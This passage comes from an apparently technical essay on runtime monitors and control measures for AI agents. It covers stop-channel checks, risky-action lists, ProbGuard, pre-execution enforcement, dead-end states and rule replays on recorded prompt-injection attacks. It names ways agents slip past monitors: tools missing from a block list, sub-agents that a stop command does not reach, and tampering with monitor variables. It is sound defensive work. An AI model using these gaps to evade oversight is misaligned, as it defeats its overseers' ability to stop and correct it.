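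### A signal in place of the power to stop

The requirement that a human can always stop the agent concerns possible futures, so no trace can settle it. The usual substitute is a check that the stop channel works now. For example, the shop might require that the channel's last signal never be more than 30 seconds old:

`G(signal_age ≤ 30)`

This rule is a state invariant, and it is stricter than the requirement in some cases and looser in others. A one-minute network fault violates it, even if the connection is about to return or someone could unplug the server. But the channel may also send its signal on time while the stop command has no effect, perhaps because the agent has started sub-agents on another machine that the command doesn't reach. The signal also doesn't show whether anyone is there to press the button. If the channel fails, up to 30 seconds pass before the monitor detects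 it.

A drill in which someone stops the agent tests more of the path than a signal does. It provides evidence only for that day and that day's configuration, so the shop would need to repeat it after every change.

A proof is another option. Lamport's *Proving Possibility Properties* describes how to prove that something always remains possible in a system specified in TLA, even though TLA formulas cannot express possibility. In a note on the paper, he presents such proofs as a sanity check on the specification. He gives the example of a cash machine, where the mathematical model would be wrong if nobody could press the button in it. A proof can therefore reveal that a design has no route to a stop, which the signal may miss, but it cannot detect a loose cable, which the signal may reveal.

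### A list of risky actions in place of intent

A monitor cannot read intent from a trace, so designers use a list of risky action types, such as `issue_refund`, `change_role` and `delete_file`. The monitor blocks these calls or asks a person to approve them. It therefore stops honest refunds but permits an e-mail with a deliberately false delivery date, because `send_email` isn't on the list. If designers added `send_email`, the monitor would catch that e-mail but would also stop every honest one.

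A list of forbidden actions is also hard to compile because tool names vary by framework. *Ghost in the Agent* catalogues tools for running code under names such as `execute_code`, `execute_python`, `python_repl_tool` and `PythonInterpreter`. Omitting some of these names leaves a way around the whole list, because a program can often delete files or send mail without calling a listed tool. A list of permitted actions avoids this gap.

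The list has an advantage over a rule about intent because it applies whether an agent deletes the wrong file by mistake or on purpose, and the damage is the same either way. I would call it a rule about possible damage, and a team should choose its entries accordingly.

### Predicting violations with ProbGuard

All these substitutes evaluate past events or the current call. ProbGuard, revised in 2026, instead acts on its estimate of future risk. Its main example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A monitor that checks only whether the ten minutes have passed would report the violation correctly, but too late to prevent it.

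ProbGuard first reduces each state to the answers to a few yes-or-no questions. For the stove, the questions are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the agent has been away for the full time limit, which a history variable records. The state is forbidden if the stove is on, the agent is out of the kitchen, and the time limit has been reached.

An expert also specifies which transitions between these abstract states are valid. In the driving version, for example, a car that has crashed cannot go on to reach its destination. These are assumptions about what can happen, not rules for the agent to obey like the allowed changes in the refund table.

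ProbGuard then learns a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one, from recorded runs. In the stove example, 31 of the 184 recorded steps from "stove off, in the kitchen" led to "stove on, in the kitchen", or 16.85 percent. ProbGuard adds one to the count of every valid transition so that it doesn't treat those missing from the recordings as impossible. If that state had four valid successors, the estimate would become 32/188, and a successor that never occurred would get 1/188. Invalid transitions keep a probability of zero.

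The chain gives each state a probability of ever reaching the forbidden one. Suppose that from "stove on, in the kitchen" the agent finishes safely with probability 0.9 and leaves with probability 0.1. Once it is away, it returns with probability 0.5, stays away within the limit with probability 0.3, and exceeds the limit with probability 0.2. (These numbers are invented.) If a is the risk while the agent is away and b the risk in the kitchen, then

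`a = 0.2 + 0.3a + 0.5b` and `b = 0.1a`

The solution is a ≈ 0.31 and b ≈ 0.03, so the probability of staying safe is about 69 percent when the agent is away and 97 percent when it is in the kitchen. ProbGuard intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold θ. It would intervene as soon as the agent left the kitchen if θ were 0.7, but only after the violation if θ were 0.5.

The chain doesn't change during a run, so each abstract state has a fixed probability that ProbGuard can calculate in advance. Looking one up takes less than 50 milliseconds with 32 abstract states. A monitor that stops the agent below the threshold is therefore enforcing a stricter rule in the sense defined above, because it uses the probabilities only to add states from which a violation is too likely to the list of forbidden states.

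ProbGuard's developers tested it on household tasks from SafeAgentBench, with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They learned each chain from 30 runs. The monitor either stopped the agent or added to its prompt a warning that gave the rule, the current state and the predicted risk. The agent could ignore the warning.

| Intervention | θ | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
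| None | | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37 percent and kept 80.4 percent of the completions the agent achieved without a monitor. Stopping runs at the same threshold reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60 percent but kept only about 18 percent of the completions. Without a monitor, the unsafe and completion rates add up to 100 percent, so apparently every run was either unsafe or complete. Under the strictest setting, about 87 percent of runs were neither. Stopping an unsafe run doesn't complete it, so the monitor must have stopped most of the runs that would have ended well.

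Warnings look better here than stopping at θ = 0.3, because they led to about as many completions with half as many unsafe runs. But they work only if the agent heeds them, and an agent following an attacker's instructions may not.

The driving tests used the Apollo simulator, whose driver combines neural networks with hand-written logic and contains no language model. In seven scenarios that ended in a traffic violation or a collision, ProbGuard always warned beforehand. The tests also measured false alarms on safe drives.

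| θ | Shortest warning | Longest warning | False alarms on safe drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

The setting that gave the longest warning, 38.66 seconds, also raised an alarm on every safe drive, so its alarms don't help a driver tell safe drives from unsafe ones. At θ = 0.3 there were no false alarms, but three of the seven scenarios had less than a second of warning. An older monitor, REDriver, gave earlier warnings than this in three scenarios at its strictest setting. The comparison doesn't include a false-alarm rate for REDriver, so it doesn't show which monitor is better.

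### What the learned chain cannot guarantee

ProbGuard also calculates how many runs it would take to formally guarantee, with 95 percent confidence, that the predicted probability is within 0.1 of the true one. The household tasks would need between 530 and 100,000 runs. Driving would need 185 to 1,016 for a weaker guarantee that covers only the property checked at runtime. The experiments used 30 runs in each case, so none of the reported probabilities has either guarantee. The paper acknowledges this and says the aim was to test whether the monitor is useful with little data, which the household figures suggest it is.

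Even with more data, the risk estimate would still depend on the abstraction. A robot with an errand waiting at the front door is more likely to leave the kitchen than one without, but both are in the state "stove on, in the kitchen". The chain therefore assigns them the same risk, which is too low for the robot with the errand and too high for the other. The guarantee covers errors in estimating the chain's probabilities, but not errors from leaving out the errand. A designer could add the errand as another yes-or-no question, but each new question can double the number of abstract states and increase the number of runs needed.

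The chain also describes the agent as it behaved during the recordings. ProbGuard doesn't update the chain at runtime, so a new model or prompt for the agent can make the chain wrong. Even a successful warning changes the agent's behaviour, but the chain's predictions for the rest of that run are still based on recordings of an agent that had received no warning.

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) presents a proof-of-concept monitor of the same name that keeps learning while the agent works. It uses a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choice of action from the uncertain result. The paper's example is RepairAgent, a program that fixes software bugs. Developers define its states by hand, such as "collect information" and "try to fix the bug", and AgentGuard updates the model after each transition. It can then calculate the highest possible probability of a successful fix or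 the smallest expected number of cycles until the agent finishes. A very high number suggests that the agent is looping, and the operator can end the run.

The expected number of cycles is another substitute for "eventually finishes" and, like a deadline, it needs a cut-off. In a Markov decision process, the maximum probability is taken over every possible way of choosing actions, so a high maximum means that some way of choosing would probably succeed, not that this agent will choose that way. Koohestani gives no figures on how well AgentGuard prevents unsafe behaviour. Updating the model during operation lets it follow changes in the agent, but the first estimates after a change rest on very few observations, just when an operator would most want to rely on them.

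## Checking an action before it runs, and avoiding states with no safe way out

A monitor that reads the trace after each call can detect an unapproved refund, but by then the customer has the money. To prevent the refund, the monitor has to sit between the agent and its tools and check each call before it runs.

### The enforcement loop

The monitor goes through five steps for each call.

1. The agent proposes a call, and the monitor holds it.
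2. The monitor computes the state that would follow, including the new values of the history variables.
3. It tests the state invariants on that next state and the transition constraints on the present and next states together.
4. If a rule fails, it blocks the call and tells the agent which rule it was. If the shop has reserved the decision for a person, it asks that person. Otherwise it runs the call.
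5. If the call ran, the monitor records the new state, corrected by what the tool returned. If not, it keeps the old state.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calls this cycle "intercept-evaluate-commit". A function Δ computes the next state s′ = Δ(s, t) from the current state s and a proposed call t, and a policy Π maps s′ to "allow" or "block". Because Π depends only on s′, it can enforce a transition constraint such as `role' ≤ role` only if s′ also contains the old role as a history variable.

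Blocking a call can change whether the monitor allows later ones. In the earlier run with three history variables, the agent refunded order 1183 without approval and then exceeded the limit of 500 euros with a refund for order 1184. With the loop in place, the monitor blocks the unapproved refund, so the total stays at 300 euros. The refund of 150 euros for order 1184 then brings the total to only 450 euros, so the monitor allows it.

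The correction in step 5 matters because the payment service may reject a refund that the monitor has already added to the total. If the service times out, the monitor can't determine whether the money was sent. Counting the amount anyway keeps refunds within the limit, but may block a later one that would have fitted.

The loop also depends on two conditions that Schneider sets out for any such monitor. Every relevant action must pass through the monitor, and the monitored program must not be able to change the monitor's variables. An agent that can run arbitrary commands on the monitor's machine may violate both conditions.

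### When the next state is uncertain

The function Δ gives a single next state, but it may be uncertain which state a call leads to. A classifier may give only a 20 percent probability that a file contains private data. A simple monitor turns each probability into a yes or no. In an example from Solko-Breslin and colleagues, two messages have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 of mentioning a confidential client. With a cut-off of 0.5, the monitor treats both as harmless and lets the agent send their contents to an outside service. If the two events are independent, the probability that at least one message mentions the client is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 59 percent.

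Assuming independence is risky. In the paper's main example, an agent redacts file A, joins the result to file B and sends the combined file to a supplier. A is sensitive with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. The combined file is sensitive if B is sensitive, or if A is sensitive and the redaction fails.

- If the three facts are independent, the risk is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2, or 27.2 percent.
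- In the worst case, the tool fails only when A is sensitive, and never when B is. The two risks then add up to 0.1 + 0.2, or 30 percent.

A company that blocks transfers at a risk of 30 percent or more would allow this one under the first calculation and block it under the second. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use the worst case, so the monitor never underestimates the risk if the individual probabilities are right. The rule `risk < 0.3` is then an ordinary state invariant.

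Calculating the worst case exactly requires considering all 2ⁿ combinations of n facts. The paper replaces this with a smaller optimisation problem, a semidefinite program, which tracks only the probability of each fact and each pair of facts. The result may be higher than the exact worst case but never lower. On two sets of recorded agent runs, the calculation took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. With a threshold of 20 percent, it blocked every run of shell commands whose exact worst case exceeded the threshold, while a method that assumed independence blocked 60 percent of them. Because the classifier probabilities were random numbers, the test measures how closely the method follows the exact worst case, not how many real leaks it would prevent.

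This caution becomes a problem in long runs. If an agent joins twenty files that each have a 5 percent risk, the worst-case combined risk is 100 percent, compared with 64 percent if the risks are independent. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can approach 1 as a run gets longer, at which point the monitor blocks every transfer. They also assume that an attacker cannot make the redaction tool fail more often.

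### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider proves that a monitor that can only halt the program can enforce only safety properties. For example, `G(refund → F mailed)` requires an e-mail at some point after every refund. If the monitor halts the agent when it proposes a refund, it also prevents acceptable runs in which an e-mail would have followed. If the monitor allows the refund, the agent may finish without e-mailing the customer. The monitor can avoid this problem only if every violation has a bad prefix, as is the case for safety properties.

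A monitor can do more if it can suppress the agent's calls and insert its own. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) model such monitors as "edit automata" in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*. In their model, the monitor must ensure that everything that reaches the outside world satisfies the requirement, and it must leave runs that already comply unchanged.

An edit automaton can enforce the e-mail rule even though the rule isn't a safety property. It holds back the refund and reports to the agent that the refund succeeded. If the agent then proposes the e-mail, the monitor issues the refund and then sends the e-mail. If the agent never proposes the e-mail, the monitor never issues the refund, which also satisfies the rule.

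Ligatti and colleagues prove that this technique works for any "renewal property" that a program can check on finite runs and that the empty run satisfies. An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its opening parts do, so on an acceptable run the monitor always reaches another point where it can release the calls it has held. The requirement that an agent eventually close every case it opens isn't a renewal property, because the agent may always open a new case before closing the previous one. It then closes every case but always has one open, so the monitor would hold its calls forever. This problem doesn't arise if all runs are finite, because every property is then a renewal property.

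Since agent runs end, this result seems to make almost any requirement enforceable, but only if the monitor can fake the results of the calls it holds back. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an e-mail, wait for the program to receive the reply, and then decide not to have sent it. The monitor can't fake `read_order` for the refund agent either, because the agent needs the real order before it can write about the kettle. Even the held refund can go wrong, because the payment service may reject it, and the monitor then has to withhold the e-mail and tell the agent that the earlier success message was false.

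A monitor can also observe some events that it cannot prevent. Basin and colleagues (2012) refine Schneider's theory by separating these events from the actions that a monitor controls. Examples are the passage of time and, in a shop, a manager withdrawing an approval. Suppose no refund may be in progress without approval. If the manager withdraws approval while the bank is processing a refund, the rule is broken and the monitor has no call to block. The monitor can enforce the weaker rule that no refund may start without approval, because only the agent's own call can break it.

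### Finding the dead-end states

Schneider's monitor can always halt the program, and running two such monitors in sequence enforces both rules. Many agent monitors instead block a single call and let the agent try another. Two rules can then together block every call the agent could make.

Suppose the refund agent must reply to a complaint within four calls and must look up the order before it replies. With two calls left and no lookup done, the agent proposes to read another file. The monitor allows the call because the next state would break neither rule. With one call left, a reply would break the lookup rule, and any other call would miss the deadline. This is a dead-end state, which breaks no rule yet but leaves the agent no sure way to avoid a violation. If the monitor then blocks every proposal, the count of remaining calls stays at one and the customer never gets an answer. Schneider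 notes that a monitor cannot enforce a step deadline by rejecting a step and letting the program continue, although it can by halting the program.

The remedy is to find the dead-end states in advance and forbid them too. Let Next(s, a) be the set of all states that may follow when the agent makes call a in state s. The computation starts from the permitted states and repeatedly removes those without a safe call:

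`Safe₀ = all permitted states`

`Safeᵢ₊₁ = { s ∈ Safeᵢ : for some call a, every state t in Next(s, a) is in Safeᵢ, and the change from s to t is allowed }`

The computation stops when a pass removes no states. With a finite number of states this always happens, because every earlier pass removes at least one. Each remaining state has a call that is certain to lead to a remaining state, so the agent can comply for as long as it runs. From a state removed in pass i, the results of the agent's calls can force a violation within i steps, whichever calls it makes. After the closing call `done`, the model has to let the run stay in its final state forever, or the computation would remove that state for having no next call.

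The example has eight permitted states, the seven in the table plus one in which the agent has replied. "Other" stands for any call except a lookup or a reply. The agent may not call `done` before it has replied.

| Calls left | Order looked up | After a lookup | After a reply | After another call | Calls to permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | no | 3 left, looked up | lookup rule broken | 3 left, not looked up | lookup, other |
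| 3 | no | 2 left, looked up | lookup rule broken | 2 left, not looked up | lookup, other |
| 2 | no | 1 left, looked up | lookup rule broken | 1 left, not looked up | lookup |
| 1 | no | deadline missed | lookup rule broken | deadline missed | none |
| 3 | yes | 2 left, looked up | replied | 2 left, looked up | all |
| 2 | yes | 1 left, looked up | replied | 1 left, looked up | all |
| 1 | yes | deadline missed | replied | deadline missed | reply |

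The first pass removes the state with one call left and no lookup made. The second pass removes nothing, so the computation stops. With two calls left and no lookup made, the monitor now permits only the lookup, because any other call leads to the removed state or breaks the lookup rule.

If the agent also needed a separate call to get approval between the lookup and the reply, the second pass would remove another state, the one with two calls left and nothing done. The monitor needs only a longer list of forbidden states to handle all of this.

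The same idea appears in robotics. In *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, de Niza, Andersson and Moreno keep a drone inside a fenced area. A position just inside the fence is permitted, but a drone flying towards the fence may be unable to stop in time. They therefore define a set C of "enforceable" states, in which every state s has an action α that is sure to stay in the set:

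`for every s in C there is an α with R(α, s) ⊆ C`

R(α, s) plays the same role as Next(s, a). The empty set also satisfies this condition, so a designer wants the largest set that does. The repeated removal finds it. For the drone, de Niza and colleagues obtain a suitable set directly by shrinking the fenced area by the distance the drone may travel before it turns back.

### When the result of a call is not certain

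In the table, each call has one known result, so a violation is certain from every dead-end state. A monitor could also find these states by looking for bad prefixes of all the rules together. This method stops working when a call's result depends on something outside the agent's control.

Ehlers and Finkbeiner (2011) show this with a coffee machine. After someone presses the coffee button, the machine must either signal a failure at the next step or eventually brew coffee. After someone presses the emergency button, it must never brew again. Suppose the machine receives a request and waits. The trace is not a bad prefix, because the machine may still brew later. But if someone presses the emergency button before it does, the machine has no way to comply, because one rule requires coffee and the other forbids it. Ehlers and Finkbeiner conclude that the machine must answer every request with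 a failure signal. Taken literally, their formulas also let it brew at the next step if nobody has pressed the emergency button by then. Either way, it must act before there is a bad prefix to detect.

The refund agent faces a similar problem if the order system sometimes fails to respond. A lookup made with two calls left may then lead to the state with one call left and no lookup, which the first pass removed. So the second pass removes the state with two calls left, the third pass removes the state with three, and the fourth pass removes the starting state. This result is correct, because no agent can guarantee a reply in time if every lookup may fail. But it is useless to a monitor, which would have to block every call.

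The designer can assume that at most one lookup fails per run and add a history variable that records whether one has failed. The starting state is then safe again, but the agent must attempt the lookup earlier. With three calls left and no lookup attempted, the monitor should permit only a lookup, because the agent may need the second call to retry and the third to reply.

*Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues, 2026) builds such assumptions into its definition of a guardrail, a set of strategies that an agent may follow. A strategy "enforces" a goal if it succeeds against every behaviour of the environment that the process description allows. If no strategy does, the paper falls back on "best-effort" strategies. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy succeeds in all the same cases and in at least one more. With two calls left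 and an unreliable order system, the lookup is still worth permitting under this standard because it may succeed, but reading another file is not, because the agent then fails however the order system behaves.

### A backup that takes over

Repeatedly removing states with no safe way out requires a list of all the states and of what each call may lead to. Control engineers often use the Simplex architecture, which needs less computation. In it, a simple, trusted controller takes over when a more capable but unverified one gets close to danger. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) extends this architecture to safety properties written in LTL. The backup controller has a "high assurance region", a set of states from which it can comply with the property forever. Each state includes the state of the rule's automaton, so the region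 accounts for the relevant history.

The main controller may leave the region if it can provide a plan for returning. At each step, the monitor gets the controller's next planned actions and simulates them.

1. If the plan returns to the region without breaking the rule, the monitor carries out the first action and stores the rest.
2. If it doesn't, the monitor carries out the rest of the last stored plan, which leads back to the region, and then the backup controller takes over.

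Abate and colleagues prove that a system starting inside the region never breaks the rule. When the results of actions are uncertain, the monitor computes a set containing every state the plan may lead to, and requires the whole set to lie in the region. If the calculation is rough, the set is too large and the monitor hands control to the backup more often than necessary. In Abate and colleagues' basic method, the backup then keeps control permanently, but they note that the main controller could resume once the system is back in the region.

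For the refund agent, the backup could be a script that looks up the order and sends a standard reply. If the order system is reliable, the script works whenever two calls are left, or one call if the agent has already looked up the order. These states, plus the one in which the agent has replied, are the same seven that remain after the repeated removal. With more complicated rules, a script may cover fewer states, which would make the monitor stricter than necessary, but the designer only has to prove that one script works.

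The monitor may also be too slow. De Niza and colleagues add a timer that makes the drone hover if no command has arrived just before the deadline. In their experiments, the solver that checked the commands sometimes took too long, and the timer kept the drone inside the fence. An agent's monitor needs a similar default for when a solver or a manager doesn't answer. For a refund, the monitor can refuse the call. Refusing calls won't meet a reply deadline measured in hours, so the default there should be the backup script.

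### Shielding and the missing model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2017) applied this kind of enforcement to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Without protection, the program may learn that an action is dangerous only by taking it. A shield corrects decisions that would violate a temporal-logic specification. An algorithm generates the shield from the specification and a simplified model of the environment. The shield doesn't depend on how the learner works internally, so the idea is attractive for language models too. In all the paper's test scenarios, the shielded learners performed at least as well as the unshielded ones, and in most of them shielding improved learning.

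Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside is the need for a model, because someone has to describe, at least approximately, which actions are unsafe and when. This is manageable for a robot on a grid, where each move leads to one of a few known squares. It is harder for a language-model agent, which calls tools that return arbitrary text and change systems other people also use. Solko-Breslin and colleagues add that agents often write and run their own scripts, whose effects nobody can model in advance. ProbGuard instead learns its model from recorded runs, so it can only estimate the risk.

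A designer could write a model in which every call may have any result, but the repeated removal would probably delete the starting state, as it did with the unreliable order system. Excluding some results from the model lets the monitor allow more actions, but the guarantee no longer holds if one of those results occurs.

A shop often needs only a much smaller model, containing just the variables in its rules. The monitor itself records the calls left, the lookup and the reply, so it can determine how each call changes them, regardless of what is in the order or the customer's messages. The eight-state example's only assumption about the outside world concerns failed lookups, and the shop can test it by counting how often two lookups have failed in the same run.

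## Where the monitor gets its facts and its rules

The monitor in the eight-state example can record everything its rules mention. Other rules depend on facts from elsewhere, such as whether a manager approved a refund or whether a bank account belongs to the customer. If such a fact is missing from the record or recorded wrongly, even a correct rule can give the wrong verdict. The rule may also be wrong, especially if a language model translated it from plain English.

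### Five rules replayed on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested what a monitor can do with existing records by passing other researchers' recorded runs through MonPoly, without running any agents themselves. Most of the runs came from two collections of attacks. In AgentDojo, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an e-mail, to make the agent carry out a second task. In STAC, each run is a chain of calls that look harmless one at a time but lead to a harmful final call.

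The team wrote five general rules, each of which requires an earlier approval for one class of risky action:

- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection, such as a lock
- moving money
- sending data to someone else
- operating a device or changing its settings

In the notation used here, the first rule is `G ∀a (destructive(a) → O approved(a))`. A program classified each tool by looking for words such as "delete" or "transfer" in its name, and recognised approvals the same way.

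The rules flagged 347 of the 483 STAC chains (71.8 percent). In AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, they flagged 1,354 of the 1,931 successful attacks (70.1 percent). They also flagged 36 of 123 benign runs (29.3 percent). Because there were so few benign runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for that rate is wide, from 22 to 38 percent.

A false-alarm rate of 29.3 percent is a serious problem if attacks are rare. Suppose one run in a hundred contains a successful attack. In 10,000 runs, the rules would flag about 70 of the 100 attacks and 2,900 of the 9,900 benign runs, so only about one alarm in 42 would be real. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for choosing which runs a person should review, but not for blocking calls.

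In 52.4 percent of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. In another 17.7 percent, a rule fired only at that call, which is still soon enough for a monitor that checks calls before they run. The user's own task may have triggered some of the early alarms, since the rules also fire on ordinary work.

Two other monitors, one of which uses a formally verified algorithm, flagged the same 347 STAC chains, so the monitor's calculations were not the problem.

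### Why the rules became a list of risky actions

Kekatos and colleagues sort policies into four classes by what a monitor needs to evaluate them. The examples here are for the refund agent.

| Class of policy | What the verdict depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action-local | The current call | The agent never deletes a file |
| Relational, history-dependent | Data from earlier in the run | The agent pays only accounts that appear in the shop's records |
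| Metric, history-dependent | How long ago something happened | A refund comes within 24 hours of approval |
| Content-semantic | The meaning of free text | No e-mail misleads the customer |

The five rules refer to the past, but on these records they behaved like policies that check only the current action. None of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs in AgentDojo contained an explicit approval, and only six of the STAC chains did. If `approved` is never true, `G(destructive → O approved)` is equivalent to `G ¬destructive`, a plain list of forbidden actions. A search for keywords in tool names would have given the same verdicts. Rules about elapsed time couldn't be tested because none of the collections recorded when a call took place.

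This explains why the results varied so much between AgentDojo's four sets of tasks.

| Tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack messages | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

In the banking tasks, both the attacker and the honest user want the agent to move money. A rule that in effect forbids payments catches almost every attack, but it also flags 19 of the 24 benign runs. The travel tasks involve few payments or messages, so the same rules rarely fire on attacked or benign runs.

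Approvals are missing partly because of how the tests work. An AgentDojo run contains a single user message, so the user can't approve anything the agent proposes later. STAC has more user messages, and a search of their text found 39 chains in which the user gave permission, but the permission came before the harmful call in only three. In τ-bench, a collection of customer-service tasks, the agent must ask the user before it changes anything, and 52.5 percent of 1,980 runs contained an approval before the change. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many the rules would catch.

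Some AgentDojo records do contain enough history for a better rule. In an example from the paper, two banking runs consist of the same three calls, which read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In the first run, the money goes to a supplier who appears in the past transactions. In the second, it goes to an account number that appears only in an attacker's e-mail. A rule can separate the two by requiring that the payee already appear in the account's data:

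`G ∀p (transfer(p) → O known_payee(p))`

For this rule, the monitor needs one history variable, the set of known payees. The rule flagged 6 of 25 benign banking runs, compared with 11 for the general rule about moving money. It also caught fewer successful attacks, flagging 70.0 percent of them compared with 79.2 percent for the general rule.

Across 700 benign banking runs by various models, the payee rule cleared 75 that the general rule had flagged and flagged no new ones, which reduced false alarms by about 11 percentage points. Kekatos and colleagues report this as highly significant, but the size of the reduction is more useful than its significance, because the payee rule could not have flagged any new runs. Without approvals, the general rule already flags every transfer. When the team also added a similar rule for e-mail recipients and kept the other general rules, false alarms across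 all four sets of tasks fell only from 29.0 to 24.2 percent, because the other rules still flagged many of the same runs.

### Twelve fields for each event

Kekatos and colleagues propose that every recorded event contain twelve fields. The table groups them by the kind of refund rule they would support.

| Fields | Rule for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| `actor`, `tool`, `action` | Only the agent's own calls count as its violations |
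| `object`, `recipient` | The approval is for the order that the agent refunds |
| `approval_id` | Each refund has its own approval |
| `timestamp` | The refund comes within 24 hours of approval |
| `source`, `trust_domain` | The payee's account number comes from the shop's records, not from an e-mail |
| `session_id` | The payee was already known before this session began |
| `state_before`, `state_after` | The account's role never rises |

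The existing collections record the tool and action, and in some runs the object and recipient. The test program already has the other information when an agent calls a tool, so recording it would take little extra work. But an `approval_id` field stays empty if the user is never given a chance to approve anything.

With `state_before` and `state_after`, a monitor can check a transition constraint such as `role' ≤ role` from a single event. Comparing one event's `state_after` with the next event's `state_before` also helps detect unrecorded changes. If the role is clerk in the first and manager in the second, something raised it between the events. The list has no separate field for amounts, so a shop that caps refunds would have to put the running total in the two states.

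The team wrote its own logs to show what timestamps would allow. MonPoly accepted a data export 12 hours after the user's consent and rejected the same export after 48 hours. The test shows that the monitor can evaluate a rule with a time limit, but it does not measure how many real attacks the rule would catch.

The shop also has to protect the record itself from tampering, because a false entry can change any verdict that depends on it.

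### How labelling errors spread

A label is the program's decision about which propositions are true in a state. One wrong label can affect many verdicts, as Kekatos and colleagues found when they checked their own program. Its list of approval words originally included "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also occurs in "Slack", so the program counted 595 calls to tools such as `invite_user_to_slack` as approvals. Each of these calls stopped all five rules from flagging anything for the rest of its run. Correcting the word list raised the share of successful attacks flagged in the Slack tasks from 40.3 to 63.9 percent.

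Better labels don't necessarily reduce false alarms. When the team replaced the program's classes for 54 tools with classes assigned by hand, the rules flagged 79.9 percent of successful AgentDojo attacks but also 43.9 percent of benign runs. The new classes marked as risky some tools that the program had missed, and honest users needed those tools too.

Small error rates also add up over a long run. Suppose a faulty label causes a false alarm at 1 percent of steps, and the errors are independent. The probability of at least one false alarm is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5 percent, in a run of 50 steps and about 87 percent in a run of 200. Keeping that probability below 5 percent for 50 steps would require an error rate of at most about 0.1 percent per step.

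Real errors are often not independent. If the monitor misreads a tool's name, the error recurs whenever the agent uses that tool, and runs that don't use it are unaffected. The same 1 percent of faulty steps would then be concentrated in fewer runs. At the opposite extreme, where no run has more than one error, half of all 50-step runs would raise a false alarm.

A labelling error can affect more steps when it sets a history variable, because the variable stays wrong until something resets it. Suppose the manager never approves anything, but at each step the labeller has a 1 percent chance of wrongly setting `approved` to true. If the monitor never resets the variable, it is wrong at step t with probability 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Over 50 steps, it would be wrong for an average of about 11 steps. A proposition that the monitor recomputes at every step, with the same error rate, would be wrong for an average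 of 0.5 steps.

A false approval permits refunds that the shop wanted to block. If the monitor wrongly sets `private` under the rule "no e-mail after a read", the agent can't send any more e-mail in that session. The shop can clear `approved` after each refund, so that a false approval permits at most one refund. It can avoid most false approvals by taking approvals from the system where the manager grants them, instead of looking for them in text.

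A misread state can affect two transitions. If the monitor records a clerk's account as an administrator's at position 5, the step from position 4 looks like a forbidden promotion and causes a false alarm. The step to position 6 looks like a demotion, which would cause a second false alarm if the shop forbade demotions too.

### A language model as the labeller

Some propositions have no system to supply them, such as whether an agent greeted a customer warmly. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, use a language model to judge these and leave the temporal part of the rule to an ordinary program. Their system, TRAC, repeats three steps:

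1. A labeller, which can be a language model, reads the agent's inputs and outputs and lists the propositions that are now true.
2. A program updates the LTL formula by the step-by-step rewriting that Winkler and colleagues compared with automata.
3. TRAC reports the rule as violated if the formula has become "false", as satisfied if it has become "true", and otherwise as undecided.

TRAC also saves every step at which the formula changed, so a person can trace how a violation happened. Alamdari and colleagues prove that its verdicts of "violated" and "satisfied" are correct if the labels are perfect. A wrong label removes that guarantee. It can also leave the formula permanently false, so a variant called TRAC_R restarts the rule after each violation and can detect later ones.

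The usual alternative is to give a language model the whole log and the rules in English and ask it to find the violations. Alamdari and colleagues compared this with TRAC_R on logs from three text-based simulations of package delivery, cooking and simple science experiments. They scored each method with F1, which falls with both missed violations and false alarms. TRAC_R scored highest throughout, and with a small model as the labeller it outperformed the largest models used as judges.

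Giving the judges examples and the correct propositions for every step did not reliably improve their scores. This suggests that the judges struggled mainly to combine events over time, rather than to recognise them. But the comparison somewhat favours TRAC_R, because the correct answers came from applying the formulas it uses to perfect labels, while the judges received the rules in English. If an English rule had a second reasonable reading, a judge that chose it would have lost points.

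A separate experiment avoids most of this ambiguity. The team generated random sequences of events and asked models whether A occurred and B occurred later. A monitor needs only one bit to remember A, however much later B occurs, but smaller models began to make more mistakes when A and B were about ten steps apart, and their accuracy eventually fell almost to chance. The strongest models did well with gaps of up to 1,000 steps but became less accurate with a more complicated formula.

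TRAC can also act before a violation. In one set of tests, it sampled possible continuations over the next three steps. When the risk of a violation was too high, it intervened by choosing the best of five proposed outputs, adding a reminder of the rule to the prompt, or switching to a copy of the model instructed only to follow the rules. For every combination of model and simulation, at least one of these methods reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance.

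### Agents without a shared history

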